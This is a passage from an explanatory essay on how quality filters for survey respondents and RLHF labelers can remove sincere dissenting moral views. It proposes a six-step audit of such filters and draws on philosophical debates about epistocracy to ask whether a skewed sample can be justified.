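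The methods did best when they removed only the lowest 2 to 4% of respondents. That is at most 5 people in DICES-350 and 8 in the Mechanical Turk survey, so most of the spammers remained. Removing nobody classifies 85% of people correctly in DICES-350 and 81% in the other survey, because that is the share of genuine respondents. MACE and Cohen's kappa beat this baseline in DICES-350 as long as they removed less than 10% of people, while CrowdTruth quickly fell below it.

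In the Mechanical Turk survey, no method classified more respondents correctly than removing nobody did. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine person subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine.

Fleisig and colleagues also measured the error that the filters introduced, meaning the difference between the average answer to each question in the filtered data and the average among genuine respondents. In the Mechanical Turk survey, the three agreement-based methods made little difference to the error while they removed less than 5% of people, but the error grew after that. In DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased the error much sooner than the others. Fleisig and colleagues conclude from both datasets that removing less than 5% is best and that every method increases the error beyond that. Answers to each question also generally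 became less varied, fastest with CrowdTruth.

If a designer knew that 15 or 19% of respondents were spammers, they might reasonably set the cut-off to remove that many. According to these results, that would be three or four times as many people as they could safely remove.

Agreement scores did poorly because most of the real spammers fell within the range of genuine respondents, both in their scores and in the variety of their answers. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who clicked at random, all three methods detected them well. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa failed because this strategy produces fairly high agreement. MACE found all of these spammers in DICES-350 but failed in the Mechanical Turk survey, where most questions had the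 same most common answer, so the spammers resembled the respondents MACE rated most competent.

The evidence comes from only two datasets, neither of which contains moral dilemmas, so the safe cut-off in a moral survey could be higher or lower than 5%. The list of spammers may also contain mistakes, because it was based partly on patterns of answers, along with attention checks and other records. This may have made people who gave fixed answers more likely to be listed, which would exaggerate how typical fixed answers are of spammers. It would also mean that some of the "spammers" were sincere people with uniform opinions.

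### People who apply one rule to every case

A designer might respond to these findings by filtering out respondents who always give the same answer. This would remove some spammers, but it would also remove people who apply one absolute rule, just as health surveys can exclude people who refuse to give up any years of life.

Suppose a survey has 20 dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. Most people call the killing acceptable in 12 cases and wrong in 8, depending on the details. A pacifist who believes killing is never permissible answers "wrong" all 20 times. If the model treats the majority's answers as correct, the pacifist misses all 12 "acceptable" cases and matches all 8 "wrong" ones, for a score of (0 + 1 − 1)² = 0 on Raykar and Yu's measure. A strict utilitarian who approves of every killing that saves more lives also scores 0. MACE can fit either set of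 answers as coming from a person with low competence who habitually clicks one button.

The filter would keep people who decide case by case and remove those with the firmest principles on both sides. If more pacifists than utilitarians take part, which seems likely in a sample with many religious respondents, the filter would also make people seem more accepting of killing than they are.

If a pacifist and a spammer both answer "wrong" to all 20 cases, no statistical method can tell them apart from those answers alone. Adding a case in which someone can save five people without anyone dying would help, since the pacifist would call the rescue acceptable and the spammer would still click "wrong". Fleisig and colleagues also recommend using completion times and test questions with known answers.

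### Matching the researchers' own answers

Some designers compare respondents' answers with the designers' own instead of with other respondents' answers. This has been common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers judged about 100 examples themselves and gave them to the company that supplied the people making the comparisons. The researchers noted that the task had no unambiguous right answers, especially when two outputs were similar.

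*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) defined a labeler's accuracy as how often they preferred the same summary as the researchers. Average accuracy was about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Labelers agreed with each other about as often, 72% of the time. Using the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This suggests some of the disagreement was noise, because combining answers reduces random error. It does not show how much of the remaining 23% was error and how much was a difference in taste.

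OpenAI chose labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the researchers wanted labelers who would notice sensitive content and respond to it well. The researchers marked texts that could arouse strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political material, and measured how often candidates marked the same ones. They also compared candidates' rankings of model answers with their own, and had candidates write responses to sensitive prompts.

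Only about 1% of the prompts used to teach the system people's preferences asked for a moral judgment, so the screening was mostly for other work. But the same labelers would have ranked the answers to the moral prompts too, and the screening itself involved moral opinions. For example, someone who thinks it is normal to say that adultery is wrong might not mark a text as judgemental when a researcher would.

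The practice spread beyond OpenAI. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, lists agreement with other labelers and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening labelers. It says developers keep only those who agree closely with experts.

A more recent review, *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025), examined 103 datasets in which raters judged how good arguments are, a subject on which thoughtful people often differ. The builders of 18 datasets chose raters for their consistency with experts, and the builders of 3 excluded raters who were inconsistent with the others. The builders of only 5 aimed for a sample balanced in some respect, such as gender or political ideology. For 45 datasets, the builders gave no information about the raters' backgrounds. Builders recorded raters' political views for 3 datasets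 and religion for 1, so hardly anyone could check whether the selection had favoured secular or liberal raters.

When dataset builders do report exclusions, the numbers can be very small. Fleisig and colleagues list three datasets that each removed one person, although in one of them that was a third of the raters. Another dataset excluded no raters but dropped some of the answers that disagreed with the rest on each item.

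Agreement scores can also change how people answer. Munir and colleagues found that dataset builders often select workers by their past accuracy, speed and agreement with others. Workers who depend on the income may then give the answers they think the client wants. A dissenter who does this will pass the filter, but their real view will be missing from the data, and comparing pass rates between groups would not reveal this.

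Munir and colleagues also describe a shift from people writing labels to checking labels that a machine suggests. Workers tend to accept a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. If many of them do, those who accept the machine's answers will score higher on agreement than those who think for themselves.

### When agreement is evidence of skill

Selecting raters by agreement makes sense when the task has right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks, such as deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, for which experts had supplied the answers. Competence scores from the better version of MACE correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with each person's accuracy. On one task, MACE recovered 93% of the correct answers, compared with 90% for majority voting. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applies Dawid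 and Skene's model to dentists' assessments of teeth. A dentist who often disagrees with the others about whether a tooth is decayed is probably worse at detecting decay, and is unlikely to have a different view of what counts as decay. Pullin and colleagues say the aim is to estimate the true category "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

The same defence applies when raters follow a shared guideline, even one about a moral subject. A company might tell raters to mark any chatbot reply that takes a side on euthanasia. Someone who believes euthanasia is murder can still apply this rule correctly, and will probably admit a mistake when shown the relevant line. Disagreement with the researchers who wrote the rule is therefore good evidence that a rater has misunderstood it. But the resulting labels only measure how well replies follow the company's policy, not what the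 raters or the public think of euthanasia.

The defence does not apply when the question asks for the respondent's own moral view. Many tasks mix questions of this kind with questions of accuracy. Which of two answers is better is mainly a matter of accuracy if the topic is tax forms, but largely a matter of values if it is assisted suicide. Suppose a hiring test has 20 comparisons, of which 15 have a right answer and 5 depend on moral opinion. One candidate gets 3 of the 15 wrong but shares the researchers' moral views, and so matches them on 17 of 20 (85%). Another gets all 15 right but disagrees on the 5 moral comparisons, and matches on 15 (75%). A cut-off of 80% would select only the less accurate candidate. If the researchers scored only the 15 comparisons with right answers, the first candidate would get 80% and the second 100%.

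Designers cannot justify an agreement filter by showing that agreement improved afterwards. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the people who agree least always raises agreement among the rest, however good their answers were.

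## Auditing a filter for lost views

Researchers who publish a dataset of opinions often describe the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in it, but they rarely publish the answers of the people they removed. Readers can therefore check the mix of groups but not whether the filter changed the mix of views. For example, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), a study in which people rated AI answers, removed about 25% of its recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or failing later quality criteria. Its demographic breakdown covers the 1,095 people who remained. Readers can't tell from the breakdown which groups the other 365 or so came from or what views they held.

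Research papers on language technology usually lack even a table of rater demographics. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers reported about 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged material. For tasks from 2022 to 2025, the papers reported the raters' gender in 8.3% of cases, age in 7.3% and political orientation in 0.7%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not check whether papers reported religion.

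Designers can check their own data for lost views in six steps. An outsider can follow most of them if the designers have kept and shared enough of the data.

### Step 1: Keep the unfiltered data and log every removal

The auditor needs a copy of the data from before cleaning, with a column for each rule that marks everyone who failed it. If someone failed three rules, all three columns should show it, because otherwise nobody can work out what each rule would have removed on its own. Designers still have to delete the answers of people who withdraw consent, but they can record how many withdrew.

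"Low quality" is too vague an entry for the log. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, and excluded two candidates after a qualification test. One failed an attention check, while the other passed the attention checks but rarely agreed with the rest about whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The second candidate may have been careless or had different politics, and an auditor can only investigate this if the log records which rule excluded them.

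Listing the rules also shows which ones depend on the view being measured. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people judged how harmful AI-generated images were. Each rater saw about 55 images, including five deliberately harmless ones that served as attention checks, and the researchers flagged anyone who chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times. The rule was meant to catch people who always clicked "Not harmful", since they would pass the attention checks. Reviewers looked at flagged raters' timing and comments before discarding anyone. But the rule triggered this review only for people who found most of the images harmless, even if that was their sincere view.

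Few researchers keep the records an audit needs. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of spam filters and found only two with usable records of removed spammers. For four of the others, researchers had identified bad raters, but those raters' answers were no longer available. One of these was Phrase Detectives, a language dataset in which spammers had identified themselves, which would have been better evidence than a researcher's guess.

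A compromise is to flag doubtful answers instead of deleting them. According to *Assessing Data Quality*, a teaching guide, the Canadian Election Study removes respondents with serious problems but keeps some weaker responses and marks them, so users can decide whether to include them.

### Step 2: Compare pass rates between groups

For each rule, the auditor calculates the share of each religion, education level, first language and culture that passed. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) includes enough data to do this by sex, ethnicity and age for DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used. It gives the demographics of all 123 raters and of the 104 who remained, so an auditor can subtract to find how many raters from each group were removed.

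| Group | Raters before filtering | Removed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 92% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 77% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 79% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 81% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 81% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 83% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 100% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 88% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 78% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 87% |

Men's odds of removal were 3.4 times women's (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10). The Latine result could easily be luck, because removing 19 raters at random would leave at least one of the five ethnic groups with no losses about 9% of the time.

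Pass rates alone do not prove that a filter is wrong or that it is harmless. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and the men may have failed more often because more of them were careless. A filter can also remove the same share of every group and still take mostly dissenters from one of them.

Pass rates also leave out people the designers excluded before the survey began. *Whose View of Safety?* recruited only people who had at least a technical or community college education, spoke fluent English and had an approval rate of at least 95 on the recruitment site. People who didn't meet these conditions aren't recorded as removals, so the auditor should also compare the recruits with the population.

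The records may not identify the group that matters. DICES-350 covers race, gender and age but not religion, so nobody can calculate a pass rate for its religious raters. Religion can matter for such judgments. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) found that ratings of toxic and hateful language differed more between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious raters.

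An auditor without these records can look for clusters of people who answer alike, but this requires many answers to each question. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried every group of three or more raters in two datasets where most comments had only five or six ratings. For some comments, the raters within every such group disagreed, so no grouping could explain the disagreement. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough.

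### Step 3: Compare the views of people removed and people kept

The auditor next checks, within each group, whether the filter removed people with one view more often than people with another. In the invented group B, it removed 56 of the 140 people who call the act wrong and 4 of the 60 who do not.

| Group B | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Call the act wrong | 56 | 84 |
| Do not call it wrong | 4 | 56 |

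The odds ratio compares the odds of removal for the two views:

odds ratio = (56 ÷ 84) ÷ (4 ÷ 56) = 9.3

If removal had nothing to do with people's views, the ratio would be close to 1. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

exp(ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/56 + 1/84 + 1/4 + 1/56))

which gives about 3.2 to 27. The interval is wide mainly because the filter removed only four people who do not call the act wrong, but all of it is well above 1. The filter is clearly removing more of one view.

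This does not yet show that the filter removed sincere answers. Suppose instead that 60 members of B click at random and split 30 to 30, while the other 140 answer sincerely and split 98 to 42. A perfect filter would remove exactly those 60, giving an odds ratio of 0.43 with an interval from 0.23 to 0.80. The ratio would differ from 1 only because the sincere answers, unlike the random clicks, did not split evenly.

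The auditor should therefore also compare the removed answers with what random clicking would produce. In the original example, 56 of the 60 people removed gave the same "wrong" answer. Random clicking would produce that many less than once in a trillion attempts. These 56 people could still be pressing the same button every time, which the next step can test.

Small groups are much harder to audit. Suppose group B has only 20 members, and the filter removes 6 of the 14 who call the act wrong and none of the 6 who do not. The share who call it wrong falls from 70% to 57%. If removal were unrelated to views, the chance that all six people removed would come from the 14 is

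(number of ways to choose 6 from 14) ÷ (number of ways to choose 6 from 20) = 3,003 ÷ 38,760 ≈ 0.08

This one-sided p-value misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. The result is already the most lopsided that six removals could produce in this direction, so the test could not have detected the problem. A small religious group can lose much of its majority view while the audit finds nothing statistically significant. The auditor should report the 13-point fall as well as the p-value, and could combine several surveys that used the same filter.

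Testing every question for every group can produce false positives. With 20 questions and five groups, there are 100 comparisons, and about five will have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if the filter is harmless. It helps to choose the most important comparisons before looking at the data.

A statistically significant difference between the people a filter removes and those it keeps may also have little effect on the overall average. Siritzky and colleagues compared 33 people who had failed their attention checks with 919 who had passed every test. The two groups differed significantly on 8 of 10 psychological traits. On a scale of impulsivity, for example, those who failed averaged 69.9 and the others 62.3. But they were so few that leaving them out changed the overall average by only about 0.3 points. Careless answers to the trait questionnaires may also explain part of the difference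 between the groups.

### Step 4: Ask flagged respondents again

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from rater error. One way is to repeat some questions. After a week or two, the auditor gives the same questions to random samples of flagged and unflagged respondents, with the answer options reordered to catch anyone who always presses the same button. If the flagged respondents repeat their answers as reliably as the others, they were not answering at random.

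The repeat rate also gives a rough estimate of how much noise the filter caught. Random clickers repeat a yes/no answer about half the time. If unflagged people repeat 95% of their answers, then

share of flagged respondents who click at random = (0.95 − flagged respondents' repeat rate) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50)

A repeat rate of 86% would mean that about 20% of flagged respondents click at random, so the filter would be removing about four people with real opinions for every random clicker. This estimate assumes that the flagged respondents with real opinions repeat their answers as often as everyone else. If they are more torn about the questions and repeat their answers less often, the estimated share of random clickers is too high.

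The auditor should also ask some of the sample to restate the question in their own words, since a retest alone can miss misunderstandings. The auditor should report how many flagged people came back, because careful people are probably more willing to return. If 20 of 60 return and most of the other 40 were careless, the filter will look worse than it was.

An outsider usually cannot contact the respondents, but may find questions that the original survey asked twice.

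### Step 5: Check whether test items work differently across groups

A group may fail a check more often because its members are less attentive, or because the item is harder for them than for equally attentive people in other groups. Psychologists call the second possibility differential item functioning. *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of using stair-climbing to measure children's development. Children in some cultures rarely get to practise on stairs, so they may fail the item even if they are as developed as children who pass.

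To test for this, the auditor fits a logistic regression, which predicts whether each person passes the item:

log odds of passing = *a* + *b* × ability + *c* × group + *d* × (ability × group)

Here "group" is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If *c* and *d* are both close to zero, people of equal ability have about the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to. If *c* is negative and *d* is zero, the item is harder for the group coded 1 at every level of ability. If *d* is not zero, the size of the gap depends on ability.

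For an attention check, the number of other checks a person passed could serve as the measure of ability. Suppose that among people who passed four of five other checks, 90% of group A and 70% of group B pass this one. The odds of passing are 9 and 2.33, so the odds ratio is about 3.9 and its natural logarithm is about 1.35. *Psychometric Properties of the Adult Executive Functioning Inventory* treats gaps below 0.64 on this logarithmic scale as too small to matter. Six of the inventory's 14 items worked differently for men and women by a statistically significant amount, but all the gaps were below that threshold.

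The same threshold may be too lenient for a filter. A gap of 0.64 could mean that 90% of one group and 83% of equally attentive people in another pass an item. If people must pass five such items, and the results are independent, 59% of the first group and 39% of the second will remain.

Items often work differently across cultures. *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* found that 30 of 40 items worked differently in at least two of the four countries it examined, the United Kingdom, Russia, Zimbabwe and India. "How much do you value yourself?" worked differently in Zimbabwe than in the other three. Attention checks may have fewer problems than these items, which ask about well-being, but the result is a good reason to test translated items before using them to exclude anyone.

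A gap in scores alone does not establish differential item functioning. According to *Sex Differences in Cognitive Reflection*, men tend to score higher than women on tests of cognitive reflection. To tell whether the test questions are unfair to women, an auditor would have to compare men and women who are equally reflective by some other measure. That measure must not be unfair in the same way. If every check in a survey is hard for people reading in a second language, matching participants by their scores on the other checks will make those people look inattentive and hide the problem. A test in their first language would be a better basis for comparison.

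### Step 6: Rerun the main result at several cut-offs and with no filter

Siritzky and colleagues recommend analysing the data both with and without the excluded participants, as the 45-country trolley study did. Trying several cut-offs also shows who is affected as the filter gets stricter. Suppose group B's survey had five attention checks, and excluding everyone who fails at least one removes the same 60 people as before. Group A's share stays at 20% at every cut-off.

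| People excluded | Removed from B: "wrong" / not | Share of B who say "wrong" | Reweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 / 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Those who fail three or more checks | 3 / 2 | 70.3% | 30.1% |
| Those who fail two or more | 18 / 3 | 68.2% | 29.6% |
| Those who fail one or more | 56 / 4 | 60% | 28% |

The loosest rule removes five people whose answers are split almost evenly, as random clicks would be. Tightening the rule from two failures to one removes another 39 people, 38 of whom call the act wrong. This table gives a designer good reason to tolerate a single failure, at least until a retest shows what those 39 people meant. The reweighted total moves by only two points, so a rerun that reported only the total could make the strictest rule look harmless.

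Many robustness checks only make the filter stricter. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which had people classify texts, automatically screened out anyone who failed an attention or bot check. The researchers then reran their main analyses without people who gave all 20 texts the same answer, and without people whose automated test scores suggested they might be bots. They could therefore test whether stricter filtering would change the results, but not whether looser filtering would. They also could not update the results for two hypotheses using the strictest sample, because the anonymised data left out the bot-test flags. Designers can only rerun an analysis unfiltered if they let people who fail a check finish the survey, which means paying for answers they may not use.

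### What a published dataset should disclose

For someone else to repeat these steps, a dataset needs to come with:

- every exclusion rule and cut-off, including recruitment requirements, and whether the designers set them before seeing the answers
- the number of people who failed each rule, and how many failed more than one
- pass rates by religion, education, language and culture, with the number of people in each group
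- the removed answers, marked as removed
- the main results without the filter.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, requires some of this in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). When members release results, they must describe their attention checks, their exclusions for speed or repetitive answers, and any other exclusions. If they took no steps to ensure quality, they must say so. They must also disclose any use of AI to clean the data and how people checked its work, which would cover language-model classifiers like those used for OpenAI's CoVal dataset. Within 30 days of a request, they must also provide details of any screening before the survey.

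The code does not require pollsters to report removals by group or share the removed answers. Members should give other researchers access to their datasets on request, but the code does not specify that these datasets should include the people who were filtered out. An outsider may therefore be unable to do step 3 even if pollsters follow every rule.

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for language-technology research that asks authors to consider data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting. The share of tasks for which papers reported filtering fell from 28.1% in 2018–2021 to 23.9% in 2022–2025, though researchers may also have filtered less as they relied less on crowdsourcing.

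Privacy is a legitimate reason to withhold some removed answers. If a dataset includes only three Sikh respondents from one region, someone who knows them might recognise their answers. AAPOR requires researchers to remove details that could identify people before sharing data. Designers can still publish tables like the one for group B, covering each important question and each group that is large enough, and let approved researchers examine the individual answers under supervision.

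## Judging whether a skewed sample can be justified

Suppose an audit finds that a reflection test removed religious respondents far more often than others, and a retest confirms that most of them meant what they said. The designers might accept all this and still defend the filter. They could say that they wanted considered moral judgments and that the people who passed are better judges. If careful thinkers happen to be more secular, then in their view nothing has gone wrong. Their argument has three steps:

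1. The ability that the test measures makes a person's moral judgments more reliable.
2. So people who pass are more reliable judges than people who fail.
3. So the filtered sample is better evidence than the unfiltered one.

Designers need this argument when a filter removes sincere judgments, as reflection tests and minimum knowledge requirements do. They do not need it if they only want to remove noise, because someone who clicked at random expressed no judgment that could be reliable or unreliable. Political philosophers have examined a very similar argument when debating epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge.

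### Extra votes for the educated

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving every citizen a vote and the better educated more than one. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund granted that, other things being equal, a population would govern itself more wisely if more of its members were well educated, but he denied that giving the educated extra votes would therefore lead to better government. According to his demographic objection, educated people may be more likely to have other traits that damage their judgment and cancel the benefit of their education. For example, if people who sought an education were more racist than others, their racism could outweigh what they learned.

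One possible repair is to give the extra votes only to a subset of educated people with the right mix of races, classes and genders, which is the political equivalent of reweighting. Estlund imagined a critic who replies that the subset might still have the wrong mix of religions, which officials could also check and correct. But the critic might next suspect a trait that nobody can measure in practice, such as hidden racism, or suspect only that some unknown trait goes along with education. Estlund's invented example is that educated people might turn out to be more sexually frustrated and govern with irrational puritanism.

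Estlund did not claim that any such trait exists. He held that political power needs a justification that nobody subject to it could reasonably reject, and he thought it reasonable to suspect hidden biases, given how often privileged groups have ruled others. One of his examples was the literacy tests for voting that the American South used before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned them. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, objects that officials designed those tests to exclude Black voters and made them so hard that anyone would have struggled. They are therefore poor evidence about tests written in good faith. The open-mindedness items about revising "beliefs" are a better example for moral surveys, because the researchers who wrote them meant well and still took two decades to notice the bias against religious respondents.

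### Why people who pass may judge worse

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens generalize Estlund's objection and locate the mistake in the move from step 1 to step 2. Step 1 compares a person who has the ability with the same person without it, while step 2 compares two different sets of people. Their example is statins, drugs that reduce the risk of cardiovascular disease. People who take statins can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because people usually start taking them when their risk is already high.

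The same thing could happen in a moral survey. Suppose 1,000 people answer questions about how lenders should treat borrowers who cannot repay, and suppose the questions have right answers. Half of the respondents have been in serious debt. Without the ability that the test measures, these people would get 70% of the answers right because of that experience, and the others would get 50%. Having the ability adds 10 points in either group. But only 20% of those who have been in debt pass the test, perhaps because they had less schooling, compared with 80% of the others.

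| | People who pass | People who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never in serious debt | 400 people, 60% right | 100 people, 50% right |
| Have been in serious debt | 100 people, 80% right | 400 people, 70% right |
| Both groups together | 64% right | 66% right |

The ability helps everyone who has it, and within each group the people who pass do better. Overall, though, the people who fail are more reliable. If a person's baseline is how accurate they would be without the ability, then

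gap between those who pass and those who fail = benefit of the ability + (average baseline of those who pass − average baseline of those who fail)

which here is 10 + (54 − 66) = −2 points.

If designers had asked about debt, they could reweight the people who passed the filter so that each group counted for half. The filtered sample would then be right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the unfiltered one. But few surveys ask about debt, and weighting by age, sex and region might barely help.

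Experience of debt is a confounder, a common cause that affects both who passes and how they judge. Ingham and Wiens discuss causes that give people different opportunities to become competent and causes that give them different motives to do so. A university, for example, may teach the skills that a test measures and also surround students with people of a particular moral outlook. Some people learn a lot about politics because they are committed partisans who want support for what they already think, so a test of political knowledge could favour them over people who have fewer prejudices but don't follow the news. Similarly, the chatbot exercise that required participants to have read and talked about AI probably favoured people who already had strong feelings about it.

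A common cause can lead people to the wrong answer without making them worse at thinking. In one of Ingham and Wiens's examples, members of a racial minority distrust a party because of its history. If the other party happens to be the better choice, their distrust leads them to vote correctly, and the better-educated majority does worse even if nobody in it is prejudiced. Similarly, suppose that going to university makes people better at trick questions and also gives them more secular friends, who influence their views on assisted suicide. A filter based on trick questions would then raise the sample's support for assisted suicide. Designers could tell whether this made the sample more accurate only if they already knew whether assisted suicide is wrong.

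Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no good reason to expect the whole population to judge worse than its most knowledgeable members, though they do not claim that it judges better. If they are right, designers cannot justify a skew just by pointing out that the remaining people passed a test. Critics also cannot treat the skew as proof that the filter made the sample less reliable. Estlund accepted a similar limit on his own argument. He said it also blocks the claim that victims of injustice have special insight into justice, since their experiences may have harmed their judgment in other ways. Anyone who used the debt example against a real filter would therefore have to show that people who have been in debt judge these questions better.

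Defenders of epistocracy could try to avoid the problem by defining competent people as those most likely to judge correctly. Ingham and Wiens reply that this definition states a goal but provides no test for identifying such people. Researchers who score respondents by agreement with the researchers' own moral verdicts have a test, but it assumes that those verdicts are right.

The objection does not apply to every use of expertise. Engineers are not a random sample of the population, but Ingham and Wiens suggest that traits such as race, gender and class may not affect which of two bridge designs a person chooses. Some questions in a kidney survey are similar, such as which patient would probably live longer after a transplant. Researchers could reasonably use a test of medical knowledge to decide whose answers to trust on that question, but the test would be much harder to defend if the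 question were whether a patient's past drinking should count against them.

### Brennan's defence

Jason Brennan is one of the best-known defenders of epistocracy. His 2018 article *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* separates the complaint that unequal representation is unfair in itself from the complaint that it will help advantaged groups and harm disadvantaged ones, and he rejects both. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he points out that real electorates are skewed too, because people with higher incomes, people in work and members of ethnic majorities generally vote at higher rates. If a skew alone made a system unjust, existing democracies would be unjust as well.

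On the second complaint, Ingham and Wiens report that Brennan relies on evidence that people mostly do not vote out of self-interest. They answer that a common cause can mislead unselfish people too. In moral surveys, for example, a respondent usually has nothing to gain from saying that assisted suicide is acceptable, but upbringing and friends may still have shaped the answer.

Brennan also recommends enlightened preference voting. Everyone votes, takes a test of political knowledge and supplies demographic information. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had been fully informed. Survey designers could similarly keep all the respondents and estimate how they would have answered with high reflection scores. But Ingham and Wiens point out that the method works only if the statisticians have measured everything important that affects both knowledge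 and votes. For example, Democrats with higher open-mindedness scores were more supportive of same-sex marriage. A model that controlled only for party and demographics would attribute this difference to open-mindedness and predict that the other Democrats would become more supportive if they were more open-minded. The real cause might be something unmeasured, such as who their friends are.

Brennan also favours a lottery in which only a random sample of citizens can vote, after taking part in training. In Claudio López-Guerra's original proposal, everyone who completes the training can vote. Ingham and Wiens accept that this avoids their objection if everyone picked takes part, because the training improves people's judgment without changing who votes. Brennan's version adds a test after the training, so the selection problem could return. For a survey, the safer equivalent would be to explain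 the facts to every respondent instead of keeping only those who already knew them.

Brennan ranked eight systems by how little extra power they give to advantaged voters. Enlightened preference voting and the lottery came first and second, and universal suffrage came third or fourth, depending on whether voting is compulsory. Giving competent voters extra votes came seventh, and letting only competent people vote came last. Most idealization filters resemble the bottom two, because they give some people's answers more weight or remove other people's answers. Brennan's argument therefore gives these filters little support, even if it succeeds as a defence of epistocracy.

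### The same doubts about unfiltered samples

In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Mulligan argues that the demographic objection to epistocracy also counts against democracy. Some people defend democracy by citing Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters choose independently between a right and a wrong option, and each is more likely than not to choose the right one, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. By Mulligan's figures, a group of more than 2,633 voters who are each right 52% of the time would outperform a single ruler who is right 98% of the time. But he says ordinary voters may share biases that cancel this benefit, such as racism and a tendency to underestimate the economic benefits of dealing with foreigners. He concludes that the demographic objection cannot be a good reason to reject epistocracy if it would also rule out democracy.

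Unfiltered survey samples can also be skewed. They include only people who joined a survey site, had spare time and could read the language, and any of these could be related to moral views. A critic therefore cannot assume that the unfiltered sample is a better guide to what is right.

The jury theorem also gives a reason to doubt step 3, because a smaller group can do worse even if each member is more reliable. If a filter halves a large sample, the members' accuracy must rise, for example from 52% to 52.8%, to keep the majority as likely to be right. That increase is small, so the smaller sample size alone is not a strong objection. Losing variety may matter more. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* discusses Hélène Landemore's argument that experts can share blind spots. A filter that leaves mostly graduates with similar backgrounds could therefore make the sample worse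 at some questions, even if each graduate is a slightly better judge.

Mulligan also thinks that Estlund made objections too easy. If people may reject a system because it might favour some trait that nobody can name, they can reject any system. He wants at least some evidence that the harmful trait exists. For moral surveys, evidence suggests that reflection scores are related to education, religion and politics, though how strongly varies between samples. This gives designers good reason to suspect that common causes influence the results. It does not show that those causes make people who pass the filter worse judges, because the views those people favour might be correct.

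### How survey answers differ from votes

Estlund demanded a justification that citizens who cannot vote could accept, because they lose influence over laws they still have to obey. People whose survey answers a researcher deletes lose no such power. A psychologist who wants to know how careful thinkers reason can study only careful thinkers without wronging anyone else. Deleting answers is more like denying people a vote if a company uses the remaining answers to decide how a widely used AI system behaves, particularly if it tells people that it is consulting the public.

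Excluding people from the vote as incompetent can also stigmatize them. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that it would devalue them in later public discussion. Survey respondents often don't know that they failed a test, so the harm to them is usually smaller. But a dataset whose documentation described most members of one faith as "low-quality respondents" could do some of the same damage. The article also argues that a better test probably wouldn't solve the problem. Political scientists who were aware of social disadvantage and wanted a valid measure of knowledge still found large gaps between demographic groups. Designers of moral surveys should probably expect similar difficulty.

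Moral judgments are also harder to check than political decisions. Political decisions sometimes have measurable results, such as a rise in unemployment, even if people disagree about how much those results matter. In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) argues that competent voters need moral knowledge too, since a well-informed electorate could still vote for racial segregation. But an exam could not just ask whether eating meat is wrong, because moral experts disagree about the answer. Kogelmann suggests testing how well people reason about ethical questions, on the assumption that people who reason well know more about morality. This test faces the same objection from Ingham and Wiens, because many people who can apply ethical theories learned to at university, where they may have picked up other moral views too. Kogelmann adds that no exam can show whether people want to do what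 is right, because those who don't can lie.

### Evidence about what is right, or a report of what people think

Whether designers can justify a skew depends on what they want the data for. Philosophers and developers sometimes use people's moral judgments as evidence about what is right, and a competence filter could in principle improve that evidence. The designers would need to explain why the ability they test for improves judgment on the survey's questions, and why other traits common among people with that ability are unlikely to do as much harm. There is a fairly good case for requiring people to pass a comprehension test about a medical procedure before surveying them on its ethics, but a much weaker one for requiring a minimum score on arithmetic puzzles.

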